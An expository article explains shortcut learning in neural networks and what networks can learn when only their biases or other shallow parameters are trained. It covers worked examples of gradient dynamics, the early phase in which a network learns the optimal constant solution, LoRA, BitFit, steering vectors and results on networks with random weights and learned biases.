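# Shortcut learning through biases and other shallow parameters, and how it differs from learning a rule

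## Weights, biases, shortcuts and rules

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system reaches right answers by a method its designers did not intend, and then fails under new conditions where the intended method would still work. Most work on it concerns neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure sets from examples. A network can lower its error on those examples without learning how the answer depends on the input. It may favour the most common answer, rely on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, or memorise individual examples. It can learn to favour the most common answer by adjusting only its biases, which are its simplest parameters.

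### What one unit computes

A network consists of many small units. Each takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies every number by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(w·x + b)

Here w·x stands for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and f is the activation function. The simplest choice of f is a step function, which gives 1 when the total, z, is above zero and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), instead rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z grows.

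The weights make the output depend on the input, while the bias adds the same amount to the total for every input. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates the bias with an amusement park that charges 2 euros to enter and half a euro per hour. The hourly rate is a weight and the entry fee is the bias, so a higher entry fee raises every visitor's bill equally. Here "bias" always means this parameter, not prejudice. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a bias is equivalent to a weight on an extra input that is always one.

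A shift that is equal for every input before f need not be equal after it. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives the example of a step unit that decides whether to go to a cheese festival. Good weather has a weight of 6, company a weight of 2 and nearby public transport a weight of 2. With a bias of −5, the unit outputs 1 exactly when the weather is good. With a bias of −3, it also outputs 1 in bad weather if there is both company and transport. Changing only the bias lets company and transport affect the output, because their weights were already there. Something similar happens on a much larger scale in trained language models, so changing only the biases is less of a restriction than it sounds.

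### Training and testing

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. The textbook chapter uses half the squared distance between the network's output and the correct output, averaged over all training examples. Gradient descent then works out, for each parameter, how the loss would respond to a small change in it, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w → w − η ∂C/∂w and b → b − η ∂C/∂b

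C is the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Programmers usually estimate these slopes from a small random batch of examples at a time, which is much faster than using all of them. The update has the same form for weights and biases. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that produce the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss, however they compute them.

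Researchers test a network on held-back items to find out whether it can do more than reproduce its training set. The test is in distribution (often written "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed) if the test items come from the same process as the training items, and out of distribution ("o.o.d.") if they differ from the training data in some systematic way.

### Four learners and one data set

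Suppose a data set has 1,000 items. Each item shows two different numbers, and the task is to say whether the left one is larger. The answer is "yes" for 900 items and "no" for the other 100. By accident, 890 of the "yes" items are in blue ink and 10 in red, while 90 of the "no" items are in red and 10 in blue. Four learners can all do well on this data set.

One always answers "yes". Another looks only at the ink and answers "yes" to blue. Another has stored all 1,000 items with their answers, and says "yes" to any pair it has not seen. The last compares the numbers. Their scores follow by arithmetic:

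| Learner | Training items | New items from the same source | New items, half of them "no", ink at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the commonest answer | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Uses the ink colour | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| Stores the examples | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Has the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four learners need only a single step unit. Its inputs are the left number, the right number, and a third input that is 1 for blue ink and 0 for red. With all weights at zero and a bias of 1, the unit outputs "yes" for everything. Weights of 0, 0 and 1 with a bias of −0.5 make it answer according to the ink color. Weights of 1, −1 and 0 with a bias of zero make it compare the numbers. The learner that stores examples needs a bigger network, closer to a lookup table. So the rule is not always the complicated option, and you can't tell from a network's size which learner it has become.

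High accuracy can mean little when one answer is much more common than the others. Google's glossary gives a more extreme example, a city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" every day is 99.93% accurate but has no predictive power. Checking accuracy separately for each answer exposes this model, because it gets every snowy day wrong. The ink learner is harder to detect because it scores 98% on new items from the same source, well above the learner that stored the examples. If the ink had matched the answer every time, the ink learner would have scored 100% in both of the first two columns, and only the last column would have distinguished it from the learner that compares the numbers.

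A network memorises when it stores the answers to particular training examples instead of a relation that covers them. It has learned a rule when its answers depend systematically on the input in a way that also holds outside the training set. A single good score is not enough to establish that a network has learned a rule.

### The definition of a shortcut

The standard account of the ink learner's failure comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that score well on the usual benchmark tests but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". ("Decision rule" is their term for any relationship between input and output, good or bad, so it is much wider than "rule" as used here.)

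Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small set of images, each showing either a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. They trained a plain three-layer network on these images, and it easily sorted new ones with the same arrangement. When they tested it on images that broke the arrangement, its accuracy fell to chance because it had associated location with category.

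At least three decision rules fit the original images: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. An in-distribution test cannot distinguish them. A test set with objects of random size would make pixel counting fail, just as moving the objects made the location rule fail. *Shortcuts*, a version of the argument for general readers written by three of the paper's authors and published in The Gradient, points out that location and shape are equally valid solutions given the training set-up. People prefer shape, but nothing in the data conveyed that preference, so there was no reason to expect the network to share it. Calling location a shortcut therefore depends on what somebody intended the network to learn. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, writing that which solution counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the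 beholder".

They sort decision rules by how widely each one generalizes. Some rules fail even on the training set. Overfit rules work on the training set but fail on new items from the same source. Shortcuts work on those new items too but fail out of distribution, while the intended solution works in all these cases. The learner that uses the ink and the one that compares the numbers fit clearly into this scheme, but the other two fit less neatly.

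Geirhos and colleagues describe a decision rule that fails even in training, in which a model labels an image "star" whenever it detects a white pixel. Both kinds of image contain white pixels, so the model labels every image "star". Its accuracy therefore depends on the share of stars in the data set. If nine images in ten were stars, it would be right 90% of the time and would start to look like a solution.

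Memorisation is also ambiguous, because whether it counts as overfitting or as a shortcut depends on the test. A learner that stores its training items and does badly on new ones has overfitted. If the test repeats or closely resembles the training items, the learner passes, as it would with any other shortcut. The same paper uses a student called Bob as an analogy for shortcut learning. He learns a chapter by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam about it. Bob succeeds because the exam tests what he memorised.

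### Spurious correlations

The link between ink and answer is a spurious correlation. In statistics, the phrase means a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both vary with the phase of the moon, though changing the tide would not change the brightness. Machine-learning researchers often use the phrase differently. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of small networks, applies it to patterns that predict the answer in the training data but are irrelevant to the function the network is supposed to learn.

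Spurious correlation is hard to define from statistics alone. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, calls an attribute A spuriously correlated with the answer Y when P(Y|A) ≠ P(Y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the answer. Ink color meets this definition, since blue ink raises the probability of "yes" from 90% to 98.9% and red ink lowers it to 10%. But the difference between the two numbers, which is the feature the learner should use, also meets it, so something outside the statistics has to mark the ink color as irrelevant.

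Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that a spurious attribute occur with more than one answer, so that relying on it produces errors somewhere in the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that a perfect correlation can be spurious too. The objection seems right, since the location of the stars and moons predicted the answer perfectly in training and so would not count as spurious under Ye and colleagues' definition. *Navigating Shortcuts* instead calls a correlation spurious when the task is not meant to depend on the feature, however strong the link. A lake in the background is therefore spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify birds by habitat, the lake is relevant and the body is spurious.

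The same survey distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of a data set, from a shortcut, which is a spurious correlation that a model relies on. A model may use only a few of the many spurious correlations in a data set, or none, so finding one in the data does not show that the model relies on it.

### Changing a language model a little

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. A last step converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues use the term "residual stream" for the running total, which is the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. It has a few hundred dimensions in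 small models and tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller, more specific set of data. In its full form it can change every parameter. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, that means 175 billion numbers for each new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the layer computes

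h = W₀x + BAx

B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The rank of the correction is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. In GPT-3, a full 12,288 by 12,288 matrix holds about 151 million weights, while a rank-one correction holds 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) trained only the biases of a language model. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, reports that BitFit updates about 0.05% of a model's parameters. Biases are the clearest example of what can be called shallow parameters, a small set of numbers that adjust a network while its other weights stay fixed. Other examples are the constants that rescale signals inside a layer and the last layer when it is trained on its own.

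A steering vector is a shallow parameter from outside the original model. An engineer adds this fixed vector v to the residual stream while the model runs, turning h into h + v. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) is an early work on the technique. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual method, which takes the average internal vector for responses that show a behaviour and subtracts the average for responses that do not. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) instead trained one vector for each layer, with every original weight frozen. Either way, the added vector acts as a bias. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* notes that the LLaMA models contain no bias terms, so a steering vector can give them one.

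A steering vector adds the same amount to a layer's output every time. A rank-one LoRA correction also pushes the output along a single fixed direction, B, but the size of the push is Ax, which varies with the input and can be zero. Sinii and colleagues therefore describe LoRA as an adaptive steering vector. A plain steering vector still has an uneven effect on what the model writes, because the later layers combine it with whatever else is in the residual stream, much as the festival unit's new bias changed some decisions and left others alone. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that the size of the effect varies from one input to the next, and that steering is unreliable for many behaviours.

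## Why networks fit the average answer first

Early in training, many networks give nearly the same answer to every input, and that answer is close to the average of the correct answers in the training set. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this average the optimal constant solution. It is the single output that gives the lowest average loss when used for every input. For squared error, it is the mean of the correct outputs. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency. If nine answers in ten are "yes", as in the data set with coloured ink, the best constant is a probability of 0.9 for "yes".

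### The two gradients of a single unit

Take a sigmoid unit with one input x. It computes z = wx + b and outputs p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), its probability for "yes". Let y be 1 when the correct answer is "yes" and 0 when it is "no". The cross-entropy loss on one example is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is (p − y)/(p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two leaves ∂L/∂z = p − y, which is simply the error. A small increase in b raises z by the same amount, and a small increase in w raises it by x times that amount. Averaged over the training set, the gradients are therefore

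∂L/∂b = mean(p − y)

∂L/∂w = mean((p − y)x)

The input does not appear in the first formula, so training adjusts the bias whenever the unit gives "yes" too much or too little probability overall. If x averages zero, training adjusts the weight only when the errors vary with x, because an error that is the same for every input cancels out.

Suppose x is +1 or −1 equally often. "Yes" is always correct when x = +1 and correct 80% of the time when x = −1. With w and b at zero, p is 0.5 everywhere, so the average error is −0.5 for x = +1 and −0.3 for x = −1. The gradient on the bias is (−0.5 − 0.3)/2 = −0.4, and the gradient on the weight is (−0.5 + 0.3)/2 = −0.1. Both gradients are negative, so both parameters rise, the bias four times as fast. With a learning rate of 1, training goes like this:

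| Step | b | w | p when x = +1 | p when x = −1 | Gradient on b | Gradient on w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.67 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.77 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

The loss starts at 0.693. The best constant prediction, p = 0.9, lowers it to 0.325, and the best possible use of x lowers it to 0.250. A unit whose output does not depend on its input could therefore achieve 83% of the possible improvement.

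The bias changes faster than the weight at first here only because the average answer is far from the unit's initial output. If "yes" had a probability of 0.9 for x = +1 and 0.1 for x = −1, the initial gradient would be zero on the bias and −0.4 on the weight, and the unit would learn the relation between input and answer from the start.

Even in the lopsided example, the unit learns the average and the gap between its two predictions at the same time. By step 3, its average prediction has moved 54% of the way from 0.5 to 0.9, and the gap has grown 48% of the way to its final size of 0.2. The average accounts for more of the early change mainly because it has farther to move. A separate phase in which the network learns almost nothing but the constant needs an additional cause.

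### How depth produces a separate phase

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, worked out that cause for a task with eight items arranged in a tree. Each item has three labels: a top-level label shared with three other items, a middle one shared with a single neighbour, and a bottom one of its own. The optimal constant solution is therefore 0.5 for each top-level label, 0.25 for each middle one and 0.125 for each bottom one. The network receives each item as seven zeros and a single 1, with the 1 in a different position for each item, so no two items share a nonzero input.

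They used a deep linear network, which has two layers of weights and no activation function:

ŷ = W²(W¹x + b)

A two-layer linear network can compute only what a single layer can, but it multiplies two matrices that both change during training, so it learns in stages, as larger networks do. Rubruck and colleagues extended an existing exact solution for such networks to include the bias.

The solution splits the correlation between inputs and outputs into separate parts called modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the labels. Its singular value s measures how strong the pairing is in the data, and d measures how large the inputs are along that pattern. If the network starts with a small strength a₀ on a mode, its strength at time t is

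a(t) = (s/d) / (1 − (1 − s/(d·a₀)) e^(−2st/τ))

where τ sets the time scale. This is an S-shaped curve: almost nothing happens, then the mode rises quickly and levels off at s/d. It reaches half its final height after roughly (τ/2s) ln(s/(d·a₀)), so a mode with three times the singular value arrives in about a third of the time. In a network with one layer, starting from zero, the curve is (s/d)(1 − e^(−dt/τ)) instead. Every mode then starts moving at once, at a pace that depends on d and not on s. The single unit above behaved in much this way: its constant input of 1 and its input x have the same mean square, so the two made similar proportional progress.

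In the tree task, the eight items share only the bias's constant input of 1. Without a bias, the constant mode has the same singular value as the mode that separates the two halves of the tree, so the network learns both together and never passes through a stage of treating all items alike. Adding the bias triples the singular value of the constant mode and leaves the others unchanged. The network then raises every output towards its average first, before separating the halves, the pairs and the single items. This happens even if the bias starts at zero.

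Rubruck and colleagues also proved a more general theorem about two tables, XᵀX and YᵀY, which hold the dot products between every pair of inputs and every pair of outputs, respectively. If all the entries are positive and the constant pattern (the same number for every example) is an eigenvector of both tables, then the constant mode has the largest singular value and the network learns it first. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the leading eigenvector of a table of positive numbers can be written with only positive entries. Every other eigenvector is at right angles to it and so must mix positive and negative entries. The constant pattern has no negative entries, so it must be the leading eigenvector.

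When all examples resemble each other a little, what they share is the strongest regularity in the data. But the eigenvector condition requires each example to have the same total similarity to the whole set. This holds exactly in the symmetrical tree and only roughly in real data, so the evidence for real data comes from experiments.

### Biases in the first and last layers

The place of the bias in the network matters too. Rubruck and colleagues compared positions with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on example j changes the output on example i. For one output unit of a two-layer linear network with a bias in each layer, at the start of training, the kernel is

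K(i, j) = σ²(2xᵢ·xⱼ + 1) + 1

where σ is the scale of the initial second-layer weights. The 1 inside the brackets comes from the first layer's bias and the 1 at the end from the last layer's bias. Neither depends on i or j, so whatever a bias learns from one example carries over to all the others in full. Neither depends on the bias's current value either, because the kernel measures how easily a parameter can change the output. The first layer's bias has to act through small second-layer weights, while the last layer's bias acts on the output directly. With σ = 0.1, its term is a hundred times as large.

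*Position* (2025), a paper on the training dynamics of layered linear models, likewise notes that the last layer's bias approaches its final value exponentially. The bias changes fastest at the start of training, when the weights of a deep network have barely grown.

### Image networks and human learners

To test networks closer to practical ones, Rubruck and colleagues kept the tree of labels but replaced the eight items with eight classes of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They trained a convolutional network with three convolutional layers and two ordinary ones. Early in training, its outputs changed in the same way for every digit and came close to the optimal constant answer, before moving on to the correct labels. As a measure of its errors, the researchers scored how firmly the network rejected labels that did not apply. At the three levels of the tree, these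 scores approached those of the constant answer, which are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

Networks also drifted towards the constant when trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), on two digit classes of which one was twice as common, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 labels such as "smiling" or "wearing hat". On the last two, this happened with both squared error and cross-entropy. CelebA is perhaps the most informative case, because nobody arranged its label frequencies for the experiment. Rubruck and colleagues note that a network in this phase is unfair to the rarer class, because it pushes everything towards the common answer.

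They also gave the tree task to ten people, with planets as the items and pictures of plants as the labels. For each planet, participants had to press three buttons, one per plant, and repeat the trial until they had it right. They trained for about an hour a day on three days. At first they wrongly chose top-level plants more often than others, even though random pressing would give the same score at every level. Someone who goes by frequency would make this mistake, since each top-level plant is right for half of the planets. Linear networks with biases and convolutional networks also made this mistake, but linear networks without biases learned the task without making it. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

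The comparison with people is only suggestive. The results match in shape, and to compare them the researchers had to turn the networks' continuous outputs into three random "presses". People may also have noticed which plants kept coming up and favoured them on purpose, which would produce the same errors for a different reason. Rubruck and colleagues leave open whether the cause in humans resembles a bias or lies in features that the stimuli share.

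### The same phase without biases

Deleting the biases looks like an obvious way to prevent all this, and in the linear network on the tree task it works. It fails once the inputs have a common average. The gradient on a weight can be split in two:

mean((p − y)x) = mean(p − y) · mean(x) + cov(p − y, x)

The last term is the covariance, which measures how much the errors vary with the input. The first term contains the average error, which also drives the bias. If the unit from the worked example had inputs of 3 and 1 instead of +1 and −1, and no bias, the gradient on its weight would be −0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = −0.9, with eight-ninths of it coming from the first term. The next step would raise the probability of "yes" for both inputs, much as a bias would.

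Rubruck and colleagues found that convolutional networks with no biases also went to the optimal constant first when trained on ordinary digits. When they placed each digit class in its own region of a larger image, so that pictures from different classes no longer overlapped, this early phase disappeared. In the ordinary digits, the strongest pattern in the table of similarities was almost constant across images, and CIFAR-10 and CelebA gave similar results. So the behaviour needs something that all examples share, and a bias is the simplest way to supply it. In the linear theory, the constant mode's contribution to the output is proportional to ȳ(x̄·x), where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and output. An input that resembles the average input is therefore pushed more strongly towards the average answer.

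In nonlinear networks, biases speed up learning of the average answer and also affect which features the network uses. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, examined networks that use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged. With biases, these networks trained much like linear ones at first, even on nonlinear problems, and relied more on features associated with simple tasks. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, studied a later stage of learning, in which 87 people and small networks sorting pictures of bees both learned one-feature rules before the full rule.

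### Setting the bias before training

If the first stretch of training only finds the average, a programmer can supply the average in advance. Andrej Karpathy's guide *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends setting the final bias to 50 for a quantity with a mean of 50. For data with one positive example to ten negatives, it recommends setting the bias so that the network starts by predicting a probability of 0.1. According to the guide, this speeds up training and removes "hockey stick" loss curves, where the network spends the steep first part "basically just learning the bias".

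In the worked example, the right starting value for the bias is b = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The errors are then −0.1 for x = +1 and +0.1 for x = −1, so the gradient on the bias is zero, while the gradient on the weight is still −0.1. Setting the bias this way skips the first phase, but it neither helps nor hinders the unit in learning about x in the second.

Larger networks may respond less neatly. In Rubruck and colleagues' test with unequal digit classes and cross-entropy, the average output started fairly close to the optimal constant, and training still drove the network towards it. Real networks also may not start from an even guess. *When Bias Meets Trainability* (Bassi et al., 2026) proves that, for a broad range of deep networks, the starting weights that make training most efficient also make the untrained network favour one class. Such a network has to correct that initial skew before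 it reaches the constant that best fits the data.

### Returning to the constant on unfamiliar inputs

Even after a network has learned to tell its inputs apart, it can return to predicting a constant when the inputs are unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues trained image and text models on eight data sets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches of objects the model had learned to recognize from photographs, and product reviews from a different source. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a small classifier could tell the new data from the training data. The less familiar the data, the closer the predictions came to the optimal constant solution. Some of the models predicted a spread as well as a mean, and their predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the constant solution requires, so the outputs were not all simply shrinking towards zero.

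Kang and colleagues examined networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to find out why their outputs approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs. Each weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the internal signals from training inputs tend to lie along those directions. Signals from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them and fade from layer to layer, until the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers replaced the signal at a late layer with zeros and ran the rest of the network, the output was very close to the optimal constant.

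The experiments examined networks after training, so they do not establish that the constant learned at the start remains as the network learns more. Kang and colleagues' theoretical model is a simplified network with one bias in its last layer. In that model, the final value of the bias depends only on the examples closest to the decision boundary, so it matches the overall average only if those examples contain the same mix of answers as the whole set.

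Networks do not always return to the constant. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool a network. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that the return occurs in networks with many inputs and bounded outputs or internal normalisation. They trained small networks without these features to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. One, with an activation function common in language models, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000, and its output kept growing linearly. Another, built from sigmoid units, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The average of x² over the training range is 3, so a network can settle on a constant far from the optimal one.

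Whether falling back on the constant is useful depends on what the constant is. Kang and colleagues built an image classifier that could abstain. It predicted the reward for each choice, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As the images became noisier, the model abstained more often, though nobody had trained it to recognise noise. An ordinary classifier drifts towards the class frequencies instead, and in the same tests it almost never abstained.

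*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a related result for tabular foundation models, which are networks that predict an entry in a table from other rows given as examples. If a query is so far from those rows that the model can no longer weight some above others, it makes the same prediction for all such queries. Its accuracy on them is therefore the share for which that prediction is correct.

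## What a network can learn when only its biases are trained

A bias on the output unit adds the same number to every answer, so training it alone can at best reach the optimal constant solution. Training a bias on a hidden unit, one whose output feeds into other units, can do much more because it changes which inputs turn the unit on.

### How a hidden bias changes a function

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden ReLU units and fixed weights:

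y = max(0, x + b₁) + max(0, −x + b₂)

Changing only the two biases gives quite different functions:

| b₁ | b₂ | y for x between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The distance of x from zero |
| 0 | −1 | x if x is positive, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | −1 | x + 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Always 2 |
| −1 | −1 | Always 0 |

On this range, a bias of −1 turns a unit off for every input, a bias of 1 keeps it on throughout, and a bias of 0 makes it switch at x = 0. The slope of y at any point is the sum of the slopes of the units that are on. With these fixed weights, that sum can only be −1, 0 or 1, so no choice of biases produces y = 3x. A network with more hidden units and more varied weights can produce more slopes.

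The pattern of units that are on also governs training. *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer and frozen random weights. Apart from a scaling constant, the slope of the output with respect to a hidden unit's bias equals the unit's output weight when the unit is on, and zero when it is off. A small change to that bias therefore shifts the output only for inputs that turn the unit on. Two inputs that turn on exactly the same units receive the same shift, however far apart they are.

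As long as no unit switches on or off, training the biases is linear regression with the units' on/off states as features. It can fit any answers to the training inputs, even random ones, if and only if no input's on/off pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise some units may have to switch, and each switch creates a new regression problem. Biases can therefore memorise arbitrary answers and can also fit a regular function.

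Switching matters less as networks get wider. Chaudhari and Moura trained networks on 30 points from a smooth function. In a network with 256 hidden units, 12.5% of the units had switched on or off for the average training input by the end of training. With 16,384 units, only 1.4% had, yet the wider network fitted the data far more closely, mainly by changing how much each unit adds to the output for inputs that already turn it on.

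### A theorem about random weights

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved that hidden biases can produce practically any function if the network is wide enough. Their network computes

y(x) = Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The weights aᵢ and wᵢ are drawn uniformly at random from the range −R to R and then frozen. The activation function φ can be ReLU or a similar continuous function that is zero below some threshold. For any continuous function h on a compact set (a bounded region that includes its edges), any tolerance ε above zero, and any small risk of failure δ, there is a finite width m at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, suitable biases bring the network within ε of h everywhere in the region.

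The proof begins with a target network that has n hidden units and comes within ε/2 of h. The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees that such a network exists for some n if all parameters are free. Its weights might be larger than R, in which case the random draw could never match them, but ReLU units can be split into smaller ones. Halving a unit's input weights, bias and output weight divides its contribution by four, so four copies of the halved unit restore it. Repeating this enough times brings every parameter into range.

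The next step is to find a copy of the target among the random units. Divide the m units, with biases also drawn at random, into blocks of n. A block counts as a copy if each of its parameters is so close to the corresponding one in the target that the outputs differ by at most ε/2. If a block has probability p of being a copy, the probability that none of them is a copy is

(1 − p)^(m/n)

However small p is, this approaches zero as m grows, so a wide enough network almost certainly contains a copy.

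Only the last step adjusts any biases. Since the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias keeps a ReLU unit at zero for all of them. This step gives such a bias to every unit outside the copy and leaves the randomly drawn biases inside the copy unchanged. The output then comes from the copy alone and is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of h. The biases in this proof only select among units that the random draw already supplied.

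The required width is enormous because a whole block has to match by luck. In an example from Williams and colleagues, the target has one input, three hidden units and one output, for a total of nine parameters. For a tolerance of 0.05 per parameter and a 10% risk of failure, the proof requires 8.34 trillion hidden units. This figure corresponds to a 1 in 22 chance of matching each parameter, and therefore a 1 in 22⁹ chance, or about 1 in 1.2 trillion, of matching a whole block. Adding a fourth hidden unit to the target would multiply the required width by about 14,000.

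Williams and colleagues stress that this bound is far too pessimistic. One reason is that the three units can be in different blocks. A random unit has a 1 in 22³ chance of matching any given one of the three, so finding them separately takes about 36,000 random units for the same 10% risk, provided the three are clearly different from one another. If training also sets the biases of the selected units, only the two weights of each unit have to match, and about 1,650 random units are enough.

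Even if the theorem held at a realistic width, it would show only that suitable biases exist, not that gradient descent finds them. It covers every continuous function on the region, from a simple rule to an elaborate table of stored answers, and does not guarantee anything about inputs outside the region.

### Experiments with random weights

Williams and colleagues then trained biases by gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Their networks had between 64 and 32,768 hidden units, with one trained bias per unit. Accuracy on held-out images rose with width, with most of the gain before about 5,000 units. Fully trained networks with the same number of trained parameters did slightly better at large sizes and worse at very small ones.

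This comparison gives the bias-trained network far more hidden units. Each picture has 784 pixels, so a fully trained network uses 795 parameters per hidden unit, and 5,000 trained parameters are enough for only about six units. The bias-trained network has 5,000 units, along with nearly four million frozen random weights.

In another experiment, the researchers used the same random weights for seven image tasks: Fashion-MNIST, ordinary handwritten digits, and characters or digits from five other scripts. The network had 32,000 hidden units, and for each task they trained a separate set of biases, one per hidden unit. For comparison, they trained all roughly 25 million parameters in a network of the same size. The bias-trained network was about as accurate on most tasks and significantly worse only on KMNIST, a set of cursive Japanese characters. Many hidden units responded strongly to pictures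 from one task and weakly to the rest, although the researchers caution that a unit can respond strongly without being useful.

Williams and colleagues also trained masks, which can only keep or remove a unit, to test whether trained biases work by silencing units, as in the proof. On handwritten digits, with 10,000 units and the same random weights, biases reached 93.4% accuracy and masks 91.9%. The mask kept about 4,500 units. The bias-trained network needed more, since removing all but its roughly 6,200 most variable units lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The two sets of units overlapped but were not the same, so selection seems to be only part of what trained biases do.

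Some results suggest that a network can learn more than a list of answers when only its biases are trained. In one task, a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, learned in this way to steer a simulated arm towards six targets on a circle. It also reached new targets on the circle reasonably well. But training took about 10,000 passes through the targets, compared with about 1,000 for a fully trained network with the same number of trained parameters.

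Bias training also works only if the random weights are suitable. When the task was to generate a particular oscillation, bias training failed if the frozen recurrent weights were too small on average. The network produced the first peak, and then its output went flat. Fully trained networks did not depend on their initial weights in this way, because training could enlarge them.

### Earlier work on logic circuits and image networks

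Before this theorem, researchers had already trained networks by adjusting only biases and similar parameters. Elser, Schmidt and Yedidia (2019), in *Monotone Learning with Rectified Wire Networks*, built networks in which every connection has its own bias. A connection with bias b that receives x passes on max(0, x − b), and each unit adds up what arrives and multiplies it by a fixed positive weight. With inputs of 0 and 1, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is an AND gate. Changing the bias from 1 to 0 gives an OR gate, except that the output is 2 when both inputs are 1, which a few extra rectifiers can correct. If the network receives every input together with its opposite, it needs no NOT gates, so suitable biases can reproduce any logic circuit.

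Learning the biases from examples is harder. Elser and colleagues proved that their training method can learn every Boolean function, which maps yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no answer. But the proof requires a hidden unit for each combination of inputs, or more than a billion units for 30 inputs, which makes the layer resemble a lookup table with a row for every combination.

In practice, smaller networks were sometimes enough. One with about 200,000 units in its last hidden layer learned a function of 30 inputs built from nested majority votes, and classified every test item correctly. Training had covered less than 1% of the possible inputs, so the network could not have succeeded by memorizing answers alone. An ordinary network learned the same function with only 50 hidden units because it could also adjust its weights.

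On MNIST digits, the bias-trained networks classified all the training images correctly but only about 95% of the test images. A support vector machine, an older method, reaches 98.6%. Depth did not help much. On the majority functions, the networks did best when only connections into the last layer switched off, which made them equivalent to networks with a single hidden layer.

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) examined a different set of shallow parameters in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*. Batch normalisation gives each internal signal of an image network a standard mean and spread, then multiplies it by a trained number γ and adds a trained number β. Only β is a bias, but they trained both and froze all other parameters at their random starting values.

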